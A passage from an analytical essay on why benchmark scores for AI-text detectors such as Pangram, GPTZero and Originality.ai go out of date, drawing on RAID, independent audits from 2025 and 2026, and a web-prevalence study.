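Dugan, Zhu and colleagues defend the fixed list by arguing that most text reaching a commercial detector comes from a few popular models. That seems right, and it is a good reason to test on a short list, but also a reason to update the list whenever the popular models change.

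### Public training data

Pangram's entry shows how useful public test material is to a developer. After training a detector on a wide range of texts, the company ran it on RAID's labelled texts, added the machine texts with the largest errors and their human counterparts to its training data, and trained the detector again. The rules allowed this, and it is a sensible way to improve a detector, but the resulting score partly measures how well the detector has learned RAID.

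The leaderboard has separate sections for detectors that trained on RAID and detectors that did not, but developers report this themselves. A company that gathers millions of texts from the internet could include some of RAID's without noticing. Hiding the labels gives only partial protection, because the human test texts come from public collections that the organisers linked to. If a detector had trained on those texts as human writing, it would give them low scores, the threshold would drop, and the detector would catch more machine texts. The organisers think this is unlikely to have mattered, since the test texts are a tiny share of those collections.

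Developers can also fit a detector to a benchmark without training on it, for example by building ten versions and keeping the one with the best RAID score. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues predicted that this would eventually inflate the scores on their own leaderboard. In a small example of what can follow, the WaveDetect variant trained on all of RAID won easily on RAID but trailed Binoculars on the newer models in EvoBench.

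### The same name for a different detector

In the 2024 paper, GPTZero caught 66.5% of RAID's unaltered machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. In a later post, the company reports that its detector caught 95.7% at 1%, a stricter test. The texts were the same, so the detector must have changed. It may have become better at recognising machine writing in general, the kinds in RAID, or both, but the two scores can't separate these effects. The company states that its training doesn't prioritise some of RAID's domains and generators.

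Commercial detectors run on their makers' computers, and the makers can replace them at any time. A research team that downloaded Binoculars in 2024 still has the same program, but a customer who bought GPTZero in 2024 now uses a different one. Old scores for commercial detectors can therefore be too low, as GPTZero's was. They can also be too high when a new generator appears whose text the detector doesn't yet recognize reliably, as Ren and colleagues found with Pangram and GPT-5.4.

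Companies' advertising makes it harder to tell when each result dates from. A page titled *Originality.ai is the Most Accurate AI Detector* relies on the 2024 RAID paper, in which Originality.ai had the highest total. GPTZero also cites RAID, in a post headed with the claim that it is officially the most accurate commercial detector. Both companies had real results to cite, but from different dates. However, further down the post, GPTZero acknowledges that SpeedAI, a detector aimed at the Chinese market, did better.

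### An audit from August 2025

Independent tests of commercial detectors on recent generators are more useful than an old leaderboard, though they also go out of date. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. These were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage.

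Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.9979 for every pairing of genre and generator, while OriginalityAI's fell as low as 0.984 and GPTZero's as low as 0.960. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on the generator. It did nearly as well on passages of fewer than 50 words, except for a few news items.

Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap" for comparing detectors whose scores mean different things. An institution decides the highest false positive rate it will accept, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under that rate, and then compares the share of machine-written texts that each detector misses. This miss rate is one minus the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. Because the institution starts from the harm it wants to limit, it never has to interpret a detector's raw scores. The table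 gives the range of miss rates over the four generators.

| Highest false positive rate allowed | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10–0.35% | 0.83–23.04% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.30% | 0.39–13.68% | 0.20–2.91% |
| 5% | 0–0.10% | 0–0.77% | 0.20–2.91% |

GPTZero's detection rate falls from 100% to under 3% because it gave 0.71% of human passages the top score on its scale. No threshold could separate those passages from the machine-written ones, so GPTZero could stay under a 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. A university with that cap would have found this version of GPTZero useless, while one with a 1% cap would have found it better than OriginalityAI on three of the four generators.

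The strictest false-positive cap that Jabarian and Imas tried, 0.01%, was too strict for their data, because one false positive among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram had one at that setting. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, which favours every detector slightly. A larger limitation is that their prompt gave the generator little more than a topic and a length.

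### A harder test in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested the effect of a more demanding prompt with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. In the first condition, each model read five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the second, it wrote on the same subject from a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

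Epoch AI recorded which version of each detector it used, because the makers can update their detectors without notice. It used each detector's verdict at the default setting.

| Texts | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero, May 2026 model | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine, short prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
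| Machine, imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific texts among the imitations, missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

The detectors were almost perfect on texts written from a short prompt, much as Jabarian and Imas had found with older models. When the model was told to imitate an author, they missed 10% to 18% of the texts, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts from Pangram and GPTZero as misses because the model had written the whole text. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

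Originality.ai's main weakness appeared to be missing machine text in the 2025 test and flagging human text in the 2026 test. In 2025, with a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.1% of human passages and missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages. In 2026 it flagged 3.8% of human passages, mostly fiction, and missed almost no machine text written from a short prompt. The version, the threshold and the texts all differed between the tests, so the cause of the change is unclear.

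Epoch AI's test has only 33 texts for each combination of genre and generator, so Pangram's 48% miss rate on Gemini's scientific imitations could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 65% in a larger sample. All three companies have released newer models since the test. Some results exist for these, such as SnapJudge's on proofs by GPT-6 Astra, but SnapJudge covers only mathematical papers, so its results don't carry over to essays or news.

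### GPTZero's claims for version 5.0

When GPTZero announced version 5.0 in 2026, it claimed that the new version was the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks, ahead of competitors including Pangram 4. The announcement doesn't list the benchmarks. If many of them resemble RAID, a detector could rank first on most of them by doing well on text from 2023 models.

The company also claims a false positive rate below 1 in 50,000 for texts the length of an essay. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 human texts without one false positive, far more than any benchmark discussed here contains. GPTZero instead offers $1,000 to the first person who finds 750 consecutive words of human writing from 2020 or earlier that version 5.0 scores as at least 75% AI, and $100 for each shorter published example it accepts. This is a better check than an old benchmark in one respect,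 since people can keep looking for as long as the offer stands. But the offer covers only false positives, and only on published or older writing, so it can't show how many texts by current models GPTZero 5.0 misses.

### What an outdated benchmark does to an estimate

Researchers also use benchmark scores to correct other measurements, and an outdated score can seriously distort the results. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains AI-generated or AI-edited text by running detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026.

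The share of pages a detector flags isn't the share that AI wrote, because the detector makes both kinds of error. If θ is the true share, then

flagged share = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

which gives θ = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages and its false positive rate is 4.5%. If it catches 72% of AI pages, the true share is 23%. If it catches only 50%, the true share is 34%. The two cases look identical in the data, so the estimate depends on knowing the true positive rate.

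Visokay and colleagues measured the false positive rate on web pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text. Their main detector, an openly available version of Pangram, used a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. It flagged 4.5% of the older pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

They had no such check for the true positive rate, since nobody has labelled the AI pages on today's web, so they took it from benchmarks, including RAID, whose generators they describe as largely from 2023. They left out one benchmark for the Pangram model because it had been trained on part of the same collection. Including that benchmark would have raised the model's apparent detection rate on wholly AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimate of AI text on the web by roughly a fifth.

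Newer generators might be easier or harder to detect than the ones in the benchmarks, so the statistical model estimates a single shift in both error rates after 2021. With that shift, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Without it, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift gradually, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how much drift they allowed. The narrow interval around 23.6% therefore holds only if the detectors' accuracy changed once and then stayed constant, which seems unlikely because new generators appeared every few months.

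The Pangram model's estimated detection rate fell on English pages, by an amount that would turn 72% into about 51%, and rose on pages with no English. The results for Binoculars, the second detector, were more worrying. It caught 73% of RAID's machine texts, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the English pages that the Pangram model flagged. Some of that gap must come from the Pangram model's own false positives and from pages that people wrote and a model edited, which Binoculars often misses. Even so, Binoculars' RAID score was a poor guide to its performance on the web in 2026.

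### Keeping a leaderboard current, and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to put a date and a version number on every score. Epoch AI did this for commercial products, and doing the same for GPTZero's two RAID results would have made them easy to interpret. However, this depends on companies numbering their versions and announcing changes. It also doesn't let anyone repeat an old test, because a company that replaces its detector usually withdraws the previous one.

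Leaderboards could also report separate results for each generator with little extra work, since the program that calculates the total already has them. Readers could then ignore GPT-2 and compare detectors on the models they expect to encounter. These separate results would be less precise than the total. RAID has thousands of machine texts per generator, but a small test like Epoch AI's has too few to rank detectors on each one. A table with eleven columns would also make it easier for a company to find one in which its detector ranks first.

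A more informative design would give each detector two scores, one on generators released before its last update and one on generators released afterwards. The second score would show how well a detector works on models its developers had not seen, which is what users of a ranking most want to know. David's tables of detectors trained on one version and tested on the next work this way, within two families. On a public leaderboard, though, a detector updated last week would have no second score until the next generator was released, and companies that update often would rarely have one. Maintainers could get round this by keeping each company's old scores in the table and showing how each version did on later models.

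Adding generators to a leaderboard requires someone to run every detector again. Developers of academic detectors often move on to other work, so the leaderboard's maintainers would have to run those detectors themselves. Commercial detectors also have fees. At the prices Jabarian and Imas list for 2025, scoring the 1,992 passages needed to add one generator to their test would cost about $70 with Pangram, $130 with OriginalityAI and $175 with GPTZero. Scoring all 672,000 texts in RAID's test set, at about 240 words each, would cost an outside tester roughly $8,000 with Pangram and $20,000 with GPTZero, though leaving out the altered texts would cut this to a twelfth.

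Keeping the test texts private would stop developers from training on them, but testing a commercial detector means sending the texts to the company that makes it, which could keep them. A test that has to remain secret therefore needs new texts for each round, including texts verified as human-written, which are scarce.

Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last, and they recommend routine public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Regular audits would let institutions reset their thresholds before a new generator or a new way of prompting became common. Bank regulators can order a test and make banks publish the result, but detection companies mostly choose their own benchmarks.
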